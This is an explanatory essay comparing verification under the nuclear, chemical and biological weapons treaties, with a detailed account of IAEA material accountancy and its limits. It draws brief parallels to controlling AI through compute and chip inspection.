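# Counting Materials or Banning Purposes: Nuclear Safeguards, the Chemical and Biological Weapons Bans, and the Control of AI

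## What the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties ban and what inspectors check

Three treaties form the core of international law against weapons of mass destruction: the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993. Power stations, hospitals and factories need much of the technology that a weapons programme needs, and the three treaties deal with this overlap in different ways. Nuclear inspectors measure plutonium and uranium and compare the results with a state's accounting records. Chemical inspectors visit plants that handle certain chemicals or make large amounts of others, while the BWC has no inspectors.

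Proposals for international control of artificial intelligence (AI) often take one of these treaties as a model. Whether the model fits depends on both the prohibition, which is what a state has promised not to do, and the verification object, which is what inspectors measure or examine to detect a broken promise. The two are easy to confuse, but they can differ. For example, the uranium in a power station's fuel store is a verification object, but owning it breaks no rule.

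### The three treaties

The NPT entered into force in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It allows China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967, to keep nuclear weapons, although every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive device, and they keep the right to use nuclear energy peacefully. They must also accept safeguards, the system of measurements, records and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna operates. In its glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA (2022) lists what inspectors try to detect in these states: diversion of declared nuclear material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the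 country. Safeguards are lighter in the five nuclear-weapon states, where each government offers a list of facilities and the agency picks some of them to safeguard.

The BWC took effect in 1975. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, puts its membership at 189 states. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire disease agents or toxins for which they have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological…*, points out that the treaty's fifteen articles take up barely half the space of a single CWC article, and that it has no system for monitoring compliance, although the NPT's negotiators had provided for one a few years earlier. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult it and, if that fails,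 complain to the United Nations Security Council, which may open an investigation. Since 1986 members have also had a political, but not legally binding, commitment to exchange information on matters such as research laboratories and biodefence programmes.

The CWC, in force since 1997, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to declare and destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspectorate in The Hague, oversees compliance. According to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), the OPCW has 193 member states, four countries remain outside, and by July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. Much of the routine work now concerns civil industry, and the OPCW shares it with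 a national authority in each member state. *The CWC Verification Regime* (Perry Robinson, 1998) describes how the national authority collects information from companies and declares it to the OPCW, whose inspectors check some of the declarations through routine visits. Member states can also face a challenge inspection at short notice and at almost any location, including undeclared sites.

### Dual-use materials

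Arms controllers call something dual-use when it has both peaceful and weapons uses. Perry Robinson gives the examples of chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which are heavily used industrial chemicals and were also among the first military poison gases. A treaty that banned them outright would close down a good part of the chemical industry.

Nuclear controls focus on a few fissile materials, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. The main ones are plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with a particular number of neutrons) that splits readily. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The IAEA classes uranium with 20 per cent or more uranium-235 as highly enriched and usable in an explosive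 without further enrichment. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor and then has to be separated chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing.

The chemical convention defines a precursor as any substance that reacts at any stage in making a toxic chemical, so a precursor may be an ordinary substance several steps away from the finished poison. Pathogens are microbes, such as bacteria and viruses, that cause disease. They multiply, so a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, such as ricin. They cannot reproduce, and chemists can synthesise some of them, so both the biological and chemical conventions cover them.

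### Chips, training compute, weights and algorithmic knowledge

Modern AI models are mathematical functions with an enormous number of adjustable values. Training adjusts those values repeatedly until the model performs well on large amounts of data. Companies train models in data centres with thousands of AI chips, which are processors that carry out many simple calculations at once.

The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. Chip makers, confusingly, quote speeds in FLOP per second and often abbreviate that to FLOPS. The two quantities connect as follows:

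training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × training time in seconds

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent of peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The training compute, or total work done by the chips, is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. With 20,000 chips, the company would reach the same total in 50 days. Because training compute also depends on how fast and how long the chips run, neither it nor the number of chips can be calculated from the other alone.

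Training produces the model weights, a file of learned numbers. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it again. Algorithmic knowledge is the know-how of designing and training models. It exists in people's heads and in papers and code, and as it improves, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. All of these are dual-use. The same chips, for example, can train a model for drug discovery or one for designing poisons.

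### Similar bans, different things to check

The NPT bans non-nuclear-weapon states from using plutonium or highly enriched uranium in nuclear explosives, but it doesn't limit how much of either they may own. It is therefore wrong, or at least much too neat, to describe the nuclear prohibition as a control on materials and the chemical and biological prohibitions as controls on intentions, as people often do. The IAEA's definition of diversion also depends on purpose. For a state with comprehensive safeguards, diversion means removing nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Such a state may even take uranium out of safeguards for a military purpose, such as fuelling a submarine, if it makes an arrangement with the agency and undertakes not to use the uranium in explosives while it is outside safeguards.

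Because of the words "purposes unknown", an inspector who establishes that ten kilograms of plutonium have left a store for no known purpose does not also have to show that somebody is building a bomb. The rule forbids a purpose, but inspectors can rely on the material accounts instead of proving that purpose. This works because a missing quantity can be alarming in itself, and the agency plans its inspections around a fixed "significant quantity" of each material, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

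The other two treaties refer explicitly to purpose. Under Article II of the CWC, as published by the OPCW, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Neither convention has a class of lawful possessors like the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. Both also cover the material itself. A drum of nerve agent held for war is a chemical weapon before anyone loads it into a shell, whereas a can of plutonium is not yet a nuclear weapon. Still, all three treaties let peaceful users keep dual-use material and forbid turning it into weapons. They differ much more in what inspectors can examine.

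Nuclear inspectors account for uranium, plutonium and thorium, and can express almost any holding in kilograms. Safeguards apply in full once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. They end only when the material has been used up, diluted until it is no longer usable, or sent to another state that takes responsibility for it.

Chemical inspectors have nothing so compact to check, because the ban covers every toxic chemical, including those that nobody has yet made. The negotiators therefore drew up lists, called schedules, which Article II says are for "the application of verification measures". Makers of unlisted chemicals have lighter reporting duties, but those chemicals are still illegal as weapons. Inspectors spend much of their time on unlisted chemicals. Of the 200 industry inspections in 2025, 130 were at "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals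 outside the schedules, and 70 were at plants with listed chemicals, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) shows what this involves in the United Kingdom. British officials gather information from about 350 organisations a year. In 2025 the OPCW made five inspections in the country to verify what the government had declared, three at plants making unlisted organic chemicals and two at the defence laboratory at Porton Down.

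Checking sites against declarations reveals little about what a government has left out. Inspectors verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that Syria declared after it joined the convention in 2013. But the OPCW has reported 26 issues with Syria's declarations since 2014, and 19 were still open in March 2026. More than 100 locations may have had some part in the old programme.

The treaties also forbid some acts that leave routine inspectors nothing to examine. Laboratories working for the OPCW found CS, a tear gas, in samples from the front lines in Ukraine. Using CS as a method of warfare breaches the CWC, but the OPCW Director-General told member states that those holding riot control agents need not accept regular inspections of them. In February 2026, five European governments announced that they had concluded someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny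 with epibatidine, a toxin originally found in a frog. The Director-General replied that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people makes it a chemical weapon, whatever its origin. The definition alone was enough for him to say so, but it is harder for routine inspectors to find such a poison before someone uses it.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological weapons but sets out nothing for inspectors to check. In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), CBW Events' running account of talks in Geneva, Richard Guthrie argues that the convention has nonetheless played a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That may be right, but without inspectors it is hard to know how well members have complied. Perry Robinson recounts that the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's own sponsors, went on developing biological weapons after the BWC took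 effect and built large production capacity for them inside its civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology industry.

Members tried to fill the gap by negotiating a legally binding protocol in the 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001. A working group set up in 2022 covers seven topics, including verification. It decides by consensus, however, and in August 2026 the United States was still raising questions about the words "legally binding". The group is due to meet next from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027.

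A rule about AI would need the same two parts. A government could prohibit training above a set amount of compute without a licence, and inspect chips to check for violations. It could also prohibit building a model for a hostile purpose, but would then have to work out what, if anything, inspectors should examine.

| Treaty | Prohibition | Counted or listed object | Trigger for inspection | Who checks |
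|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Making or acquiring nuclear explosives, for all members except the five nuclear-weapon states | Uranium, plutonium and thorium, by weight | Holding nuclear material under safeguards | IAEA |
| CWC | Toxic chemicals and precursors held for other than permitted purposes; any use of chemical weapons | Chemicals in three schedules; output of unlisted organic chemicals | Activity with listed chemicals above set amounts; more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals (30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine); a challenge by another member | OPCW, with national authorities |
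| BWC | Pathogens and toxins of types or in quantities without a peaceful justification; weapons to deliver them | None | No routine trigger; a complaint to the Security Council may lead to an investigation | No standing inspectorate |

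## How nuclear material accountancy works

Nuclear material accountancy means measuring and recording nuclear material so that inspectors can compare how much is present with how much should be. Plant operators keep the records, a national authority collects them and reports to the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors check both the records and the material. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. How often and how closely inspectors check a material depends largely on how much of it is needed for a bomb and how quickly it could be made into one.

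### Significant quantities

The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines a significant quantity (SQ) as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". This differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction under given conditions. The SQ allows for the plutonium or uranium that bomb-makers lose in chemical processing and machining.

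| Material | One significant quantity | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80 per cent plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium | Direct use |
| Uranium-233, which forms when thorium sits in a reactor | 8 kg of uranium-233 | Direct use |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Direct use |
| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | Indirect use |
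| Thorium | 20 tonnes of thorium | Indirect use |

Direct-use material can be made into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or time in a reactor. The enriched-uranium figures cover only the uranium-235, so the total weight depends on the enrichment. One significant quantity (SQ) of highly enriched uranium is about 28 kg of metal at 90 per cent enrichment but 125 kg at 20 per cent. One SQ of ordinary power-reactor fuel, enriched to around 4 per cent, contains nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium.

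In 1977, an advisory group of safeguards experts gave the agency numerical goals for quantities, detection times and detection probabilities (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. Critics, including Cochran, think the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are far too high, but the agency still uses them. Inspectors aim to check enough to conclude that no significant quantity (SQ) of material has gone missing. The SQ does not limit how much a state may own.

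### Conversion times and the frequency of inspections

Conversion time is the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a weapon. The IAEA pessimistically assumes that the state has already built the workshops, practised with substitute materials, and assembled and tested all the weapon's non-nuclear parts. The estimate excludes the time needed for transporting the material to the workshop and for final assembly.

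| Starting material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds such as plutonium oxide; fresh fuel or scrap containing these materials | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

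The goals in the last column come from the 2001 edition of the glossary, which Cochran quotes, and they tie the timing of checks to conversion time. An inspector who visited a plutonium store once a year might discover that plutonium had been removed eleven months earlier, long after somebody could have made it into bomb parts. So the agency aims to check separated plutonium about every month, spent fuel about every three months, and low-enriched uranium about once a year. A full stocktaking normally happens once a year, and inspectors also make shorter interim visits.

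The estimate for metal seems realistic. Cochran infers from shipping records that Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium components for the Hiroshima bomb in 1945. But he is puzzled that the agency allows itself a month to detect the loss of material that a state could convert in ten days. He also argues that even a month is too short for diplomats to respond, and that inspections happen less often than planned because of a shortage of money and resistance from member states. These objections are fair, but they are partly about what happens after detection, which an inspection schedule cannot determine.

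The agency now adapts its plans to each state, and it may inspect less often where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The one-month goal for highly enriched uranium still applies. The agency cited it in a letter to Iran in July 2025, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

### Drawing up a material balance

Operators and inspectors divide nuclear sites into material balance areas. Each area may be a whole reactor or one part of a factory, as long as the operator can measure all the nuclear material that enters and leaves and establish how much is inside. Operators take these measurements at fixed places, such as a tank or a weighing station, and record the results in grams of plutonium or enriched uranium. They also record the material's isotopes, chemical form and container.

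At the end of each accounting period the operator takes a physical inventory, which means listing and measuring everything on hand. The expected stock comes from the books: the previous physical inventory, plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the gap between the two:

MUF = (beginning stock + additions − removals) − ending stock

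Additions include deliveries and any plutonium that forms in a reactor. Removals include shipments, measured waste, and atoms that have split or decayed. Suppose a plant begins the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and discards 2 kg in waste. The plant should then have 318 kg according to its records. If the operator finds 316.5 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1.5 kg. MUF is negative if the operator finds more plutonium than the records show.

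*Data*, a compilation by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC) in Tokyo, gives part of Japan's plutonium accounts for 2004. The operator moved 5.9 kg into stored waste, recovered 4.3 kg from waste and lost 1.6 kg to radioactive decay. The accounts listed another 1.0 kg as material unaccounted for.

A gap of a kilogram or so proves little on its own, because every figure in the equation comes from an imperfect measurement. Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its standard error, σMUF, which describes the typical size of the gap that measurement error alone would produce. If the errors in the four terms are independent, they combine as follows:

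σMUF = √(σ²beginning + σ²additions + σ²removals + σ²ending)

Suppose the standard errors in the example are 1.0 kg for each of the two inventories and 1.5 kg each for additions and removals. Then σMUF is about 2.5 kg, and a MUF of 1.5 kg is well within the normal range. A MUF of 9 kg would be more than three standard errors from zero. If nothing were missing and the errors followed a normal distribution, a gap that large in either direction would occur less than 0.3 per cent of the time.

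Inspectors usually set the threshold for an alarm at two or three standard errors. A lower threshold catches smaller losses but produces more false alarms, each of which leads to an investigation and perhaps an accusation against an innocent state. Material may still be missing when a result falls within the threshold, because inspectors cannot distinguish a loss from measurement error in that range. How much this matters depends on the size of σMUF, which in turn depends on whether the material comes in pieces or in bulk.

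### Counting and sampling separate items

A fuel assembly is a bundle of metal rods full of uranium pellets. Each assembly has a serial number and stays intact from its arrival at a reactor, through its time in the core, to its storage in a cooling pond. In a material balance area that holds only such items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero. Any other figure points to a mistake or a missing item, and the operator has to explain it.

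Inspectors can't measure every item on every visit, so they choose some at random from the operator's list. Suppose a store has N containers and a state has emptied d of them. An inspector who checks n containers has roughly a (1 − n/N) chance of missing any particular empty one, and so about a (1 − n/N)^d chance of missing all of them. If β is the highest acceptable chance of missing them all, solving for n gives the formula that the IAEA uses:

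n = N × (1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up

If a facility holds 500 sealed containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, a state would have to empty four of them to obtain one SQ, so d = 4. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one emptied container (β = 0.1), the inspector has to check 219. A 50 per cent chance requires checking 80, and a 20 per cent chance requires checking 28. These three probabilities are the agency's usual high, medium and low settings.

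The inspector needs far fewer checks when the state has to take material from many containers. If each of 500 containers held 100 grams, the state would need to empty 80 to collect 8 kg, and 15 random checks would give the inspector a 90 per cent chance of catching it. If each held 8 kg, the state would need to empty only one, and the inspector would have to check 450 for the same chance. Many small items are therefore easier to protect by sampling than a few large ones.

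The formula assumes that an inspector who picks an emptied container will always recognise it. That is reasonable if all the plutonium is gone, which the agency calls a gross defect. But a state could instead take half the contents of eight containers (a partial defect) or 16 grams from each of the 500 (a bias defect). In the last case, every container is missing only 0.8 per cent of its contents, and a quick radiation reading may not show it. Inspectors therefore use fast, crude instruments on many items and slow, precise ones on a few.

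Seals reduce how much inspectors have to remeasure. After measuring a container, inspectors can close it with a wire or fibre-optic loop secured by a uniquely marked seal. If the seal and the container are both intact on the next visit, the earlier measurement still holds. Some seals are battery-powered and record every opening electronically.

### Powders and solutions

Factories that enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess spent fuel handle nuclear material in bulk, as gas, powder or liquid, so it cannot be counted item by item. Workers pour it, dissolve it, heat it and split it into new batches, and some of it sticks to pipes and filters. A non-zero figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) is normal at such a plant, and inspectors check whether it is larger than measurement error would explain.

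In the 1970s the IAEA published the standard errors it expected operators to achieve when closing a balance. The figure is 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.3 per cent for uranium fuel manufacture, 0.5 per cent for plutonium fuel manufacture and 1 per cent for plutonium at a reprocessing plant. It is 25 per cent for separate waste stores, where small amounts of plutonium are scattered through drums of waste.

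One per cent sounds precise, and at a small plant it is. Plutonium makes up roughly 1 per cent of typical spent fuel from power reactors, so an experimental reprocessing plant that took in 80 tonnes of fuel a year would separate about 800 kg of it, with a standard error of 8 kg, or one SQ. A commercial plant ten times the size would separate about 8 tonnes:

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg = 10 significant quantities

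The plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan, designed for 800 tonnes of fuel a year, is on this scale. Its completion date has slipped repeatedly, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

Ten SQs is only one standard error, and a loss must be larger than that to be detected reliably. If inspectors raise the alarm whenever MUF exceeds 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kg, an innocent state will trigger it in 5 per cent of years. A true loss must be about 3.3 standard errors (263 kg, or 33 SQs) to have a 95 per cent chance of triggering it. Taking a single SQ would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same false-alarm rate and chance of detection, an annual balance would need a standard error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of throughput.

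The 1 per cent figure is old, however. In the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), the agency says that it reflects what operators could do several decades ago, although it still serves as an overall limit. The same document lists what a competent laboratory should now achieve on individual measurements, and separates two kinds of error. Random error varies from one measurement to the next and tends to cancel out over many batches. Systematic error, such as a slightly wrong calibration, pushes every result in the same direction and doesn't cancel. For a year's total made up of n equal batches, with a relative random error r and a relative systematic error s on each, the standard error is:

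σtotal = total × √(r²/n + s²)

To determine how much plutonium enters a modern reprocessing plant, the operator measures the volume and density of the solution in a tank, takes a sample and analyses its plutonium content. The agency's target values for measurement error in these four steps combine to about 0.37 per cent random error and 0.30 per cent systematic error. Over several hundred batches the random error averages out almost entirely, but the systematic error remains and comes to about 24 kg on 8 tonnes of plutonium.

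That is a big improvement on 80 kg, and recalibrating during the year might reduce it further. But it is still three SQs and covers only the plutonium going in. The operator also has to measure the product, the waste and what remains in the equipment. Even the better instruments are far less accurate than the annual balance alone would require.

### Abrupt and protracted diversion

A state could take plutonium from a plant like this all at once or a little at a time. The IAEA calls it "abrupt diversion" when a state removes a whole SQ in a single action, and "protracted diversion" when it removes small amounts that add up to an SQ over the accounting period. To collect 8 kg in a year, a state would need to take only about 150 grams a week.

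Inspectors use frequent interim checks to look for abrupt diversion, because the material could be made into a weapon before the next full stocktaking. Protracted diversion is harder to see, because each theft may be smaller than the error in that week's measurements. Inspectors therefore also examine the annual balance and add up MUF over several periods to see whether it keeps drifting in the same direction. Random errors should be positive about as often as negative, but a biased instrument can also cause a steady drift, so even a clear trend needs investigation.

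The diverter must also decide whether to falsify the records. A diverter who keeps them accurate lets the missing plutonium appear as MUF, hoping inspectors will attribute it to measurement error. The agency calls this diversion into MUF. If the diverter instead falsifies the records to show the plutonium still in its container, MUF looks normal, but an inspector who measures the container will get a lower figure than the operator recorded. A state could also exaggerate the plutonium in its waste, which reduces MUF on paper, or borrow material from another plant for the day of an inspection. Inspectors guard against borrowing by visiting related plants at the same time. They also calculate MUF from their own measurements, which can reveal diversion whether or not the operator has falsified the records.

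Cochran argues that the usual inventory differences are so large that a state with a large declared reprocessing plant could take one SQ in about a month without the agency noticing, unless somebody informed on it. This is plausible for the material balance alone but less convincing for safeguards as a whole, since the state would also have to get the plutonium past cameras, radiation detectors and, at large plants, inspectors on site.

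### The missing plutonium at Tokai

Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, shows how hard it can be to interpret a discrepancy. In January 2003 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than expected. The shortfall was about 3 per cent of the total and enough, on the agency's figures, for 25 bombs.

The 206 kg was a shipper/receiver difference rather than MUF in the strict sense. Nobody can accurately measure the plutonium in spent fuel while it is still inside the rods, so the power company calculates how much should have formed in the reactor. The reprocessing plant makes the first accurate measurement after dissolving the fuel, and the shipper/receiver difference is the gap between the two figures. MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a paper from Japan's science ministry, attributes the gap partly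 to inaccurate computer codes for estimating plutonium production in the reactors. The plant had also underestimated the plutonium stuck to the chopped-up metal tubes that it threw away before the measurement, and some plutonium had decayed while the fuel was waiting. Decay matters over a long wait because one isotope, plutonium-241, loses half its atoms in about 14 years.

The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that by April 2003 the ministry had cut the discrepancy to 59 kg and blamed a computational error for the higher number. The gap was now under 1 per cent of the plutonium extracted, but still more than seven SQs. In UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said he remained confident that nobody had diverted any material from Tokai. The agency had inspected the plant since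 it opened, and in 1996 it had agreed with Japan on random sampling of the highly radioactive liquid waste in the plant's tanks.

The innocent explanation is probably right, because it fits the known weaknesses of the measurements and the agency expected the corrected figures to match its own data. But the accounts alone did not show where the plutonium might have gone. A working group of the operator, the Japanese government and the agency had to reconstruct that, in some cases decades after workers had discarded the tubes.

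Plutonium can also build up inside a plant. The anti-nuclear group WISE reported that about 70 kg had accumulated as residue in a Japanese facility, and that officials had known about the problem since 1988. The officials insisted that they knew where the plutonium was and that inspectors had verified it during a routine monthly visit. Even if they were right, the residue held nearly nine SQs in a form much harder to measure than powder in a can.

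### Near-real-time accounting

Waiting a year for each balance makes all these problems worse, because a year's throughput passes through the instruments before anyone compares the result with the books. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps up-to-date records of every item and movement and shares them with the inspectors, who can then draw up a balance every few weeks or days without stopping the plant. Where the operator cannot measure the material inside a machine, it estimates the amount and states the uncertainty.

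The gain is largest for abrupt diversion. At a plant handling 8 tonnes a year, about 154 kg passes through in a week. If the measurement error is still 1 per cent, the standard error on that flow is only 1.5 kg. But the weekly balance also depends on the plutonium inside the equipment. If the plant holds 300 kg in its tanks and pipes and can estimate that to within 1 per cent, the inventories at the beginning and end of the week add an error of about 4 kg. The total standard error is then roughly 4.5 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg (one SQ) is less than two standard errors. An inspector might well notice it, but could easily miss it.

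Protracted diversion remains difficult to detect. A weekly loss of 150 grams does not stand out against an error of 4.5 kg, so inspectors have to add the balances together. Over 52 weeks, most of the uncertainty about the inventory in the equipment cancels out, because each week's ending inventory is the next week's beginning inventory. Errors in the flow do not cancel in this way, and over the year they add up to about 11 kg if they are purely random from week to week, or to 80 kg again if they are purely systematic. Frequent accounting therefore cannot replace good calibration, although it gives inspectors more chances to spot a change in the pattern.

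### Containment, surveillance and inspectors

Safeguards at large plants also rely on containment and surveillance. Containment means the walls, tanks and containers that make it hard to move material unseen, together with the seals that show whether anyone has opened them. Surveillance relies mainly on cameras, which inspectors supplement with radiation detectors at doorways and unattended instruments that can send data to Vienna. Together these measures maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where verified material is. If a camera shows that nobody has entered a store since the last inspection, inspectors may not have to measure everything in it again.

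These measures do not depend on the plant's throughput. Suppose the error on the annual balance is 80 kg, but every can of plutonium has to leave through a doorway with a radiation detector. To remove 8 kg, a state would have to defeat the detector or find another way out, and a large σMUF would not help it do either.

Cameras and seals do not measure plutonium. Inspectors who find a broken seal or a gap in the footage cannot tell from that alone whether any material is missing, and the IAEA says they have to verify the material itself. This may take an afternoon for a sealed container, but for a factory full of solutions inspectors must return to the material balance, with all its errors. That is a good reason not to treat surveillance as a replacement for accountancy. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* similarly argues against the agency's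 efforts to streamline its inspections if they come at the expense of better accounting at declared plants.

The limits on routine inspection also reflect the difference between items and bulk material. Inspectors may spend at most 50 person-days a year at a reactor or a sealed store. For a plant that handles plutonium, the maximum number of person-days is 30 times the square root of its stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger, but this maximum is never set below 450. A throughput of 8 tonnes a year gives a maximum of about 2,700 person-days, enough to keep several inspectors on site all the time.

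Continuity of knowledge lasts only as long as inspectors have access. The IAEA reported in November 2025 that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the enriched uranium at Iranian sites that Israel and the United States had attacked that June. After such a break, inspectors cannot rely on old seals and footage to establish where the material is, so they have to find it and measure it again.

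## What counting fissile material misses

A clean material balance is reassuring only if the amount inspectors look for is no larger than a bomb needs, the state has declared all its material, inspectors can keep track of that material, and the state can't do anything seriously wrong without touching it. Critics have challenged the first assumption for decades, and events in Iraq and Iran have undermined the others.

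### Disputes over the significant quantity

Cochran and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, have argued that the significant quantities of 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for highly enriched uranium are technically indefensible and should fall by a factor of about eight, to 1 kg and roughly 3 kg. The NRDC based its case on estimates of how much material a simple fission weapon needs, which depend on the builder's skill and the size of the explosion.

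| Explosive yield | Builder's skill | Weapon-grade plutonium | Highly enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | Low | 3 kg | 8 kg |
| 1 kiloton | High | 1 kg | 2.5 kg |
| 20 kilotons | Low | 6 kg | 16 kg |
| 20 kilotons | High | 3 kg | 5 kg |

The eightfold cut fits only the extreme case of a highly skilled builder who wants a 1-kiloton weapon. A state making its first bomb would probably have less skill and want something closer to 20 kilotons, about the power of the Nagasaki bomb. It would need 6 kg of plutonium in the finished weapon and lose more in processing, so 8 kg looks reasonable for a beginner. The 25 kg value for uranium-235 is harder to defend, because on the NRDC's figures even a beginner would need that much only if it lost about two-fifths of it in processing.

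According to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's value, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore also argues that the significant quantity is only a planning figure, although people often describe it as the least material that will make a bomb. If the IAEA adopted the 4 kg value, he estimates, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change to the values becomes a political dispute among the states that fund it.

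The extra work would vary from place to place. In a store of 500 sealed containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, an inspector now has to check 219 for a 90 per cent chance of detection. That would rise to 342 if the SQ were 4 kg, and to 450 if it were 2 kg. At a large reprocessing plant, a lower value would make little practical difference, because measurement error there already exceeds the present SQ. If the SQ were 1 kg, an error of 24 kg would be 24 SQs instead of three. Moore accepts that if a state can divert enough for a weapon without detection, there is an arguable "hole" in the system. Lower values would show more of that hole, but closing it would take more inspectors and better measurements.

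Critics also dispute the boundary at 20 per cent enrichment, below which the IAEA treats uranium as unusable in a bomb without further enrichment. In *Science* in 2024, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, and four co-authors argued that between several hundred kilograms and about a tonne of uranium at 19.75 per cent could make a bomb without further enrichment. Several companies want to use uranium just under the 20 per cent line as fuel in new kinds of reactor. Moore was responding to Lyman's November 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the weapons potential of this fuel.

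Safeguards change abruptly at 20 per cent enrichment, although the uranium's physical properties do not. One SQ is 125 kg of uranium at 20 per cent but 380 kg at 19.75 per cent, and the goal for detecting a diversion goes from one month to one year. The higher figure is hard to justify for a state that has centrifuges, the machines most enrichment plants use, because enriching natural uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. Cochran calculates that 375 kg of uranium at 20 per cent, which contains the 75 kg of uranium-235 in one SQ of low-enriched uranium, would yield almost 80 kg at 93.5 per cent, or three SQs of highly enriched uranium. If Lyman and his colleagues are right, 380 kg might even be enough for a crude and very heavy bomb without further enrichment, and a yearly check would be much too slow.

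### Material that a state has not declared

Inspectors distinguish between the correctness of a state's declaration and its completeness. A declaration is correct if the material in it is where the state says, in the stated amount and form, and complete if the state has left nothing out. The material balance mainly tests correctness, so a government that feeds secret uranium into a secret plant can still show accurate accounts at every site inspectors visit.

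Iraq did roughly this in the 1980s. It had joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers to search the country. The inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings they had never had reason to enter. One method used huge electromagnets, a technique the United States had tried in the Second World War and most experts considered obsolete. Iraq had also put undeclared uranium into a reactor under safeguards and extracted a few grams of plutonium.

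The accounts of declared material had not failed. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to take highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and quickly make one bomb, but the war stopped the plan and inspectors later accounted for the fuel. Iraq's larger weapons effort lay outside the accounts. The IAEA already had a legal right to ask for special inspections at undeclared sites, but it had little information about where to look.

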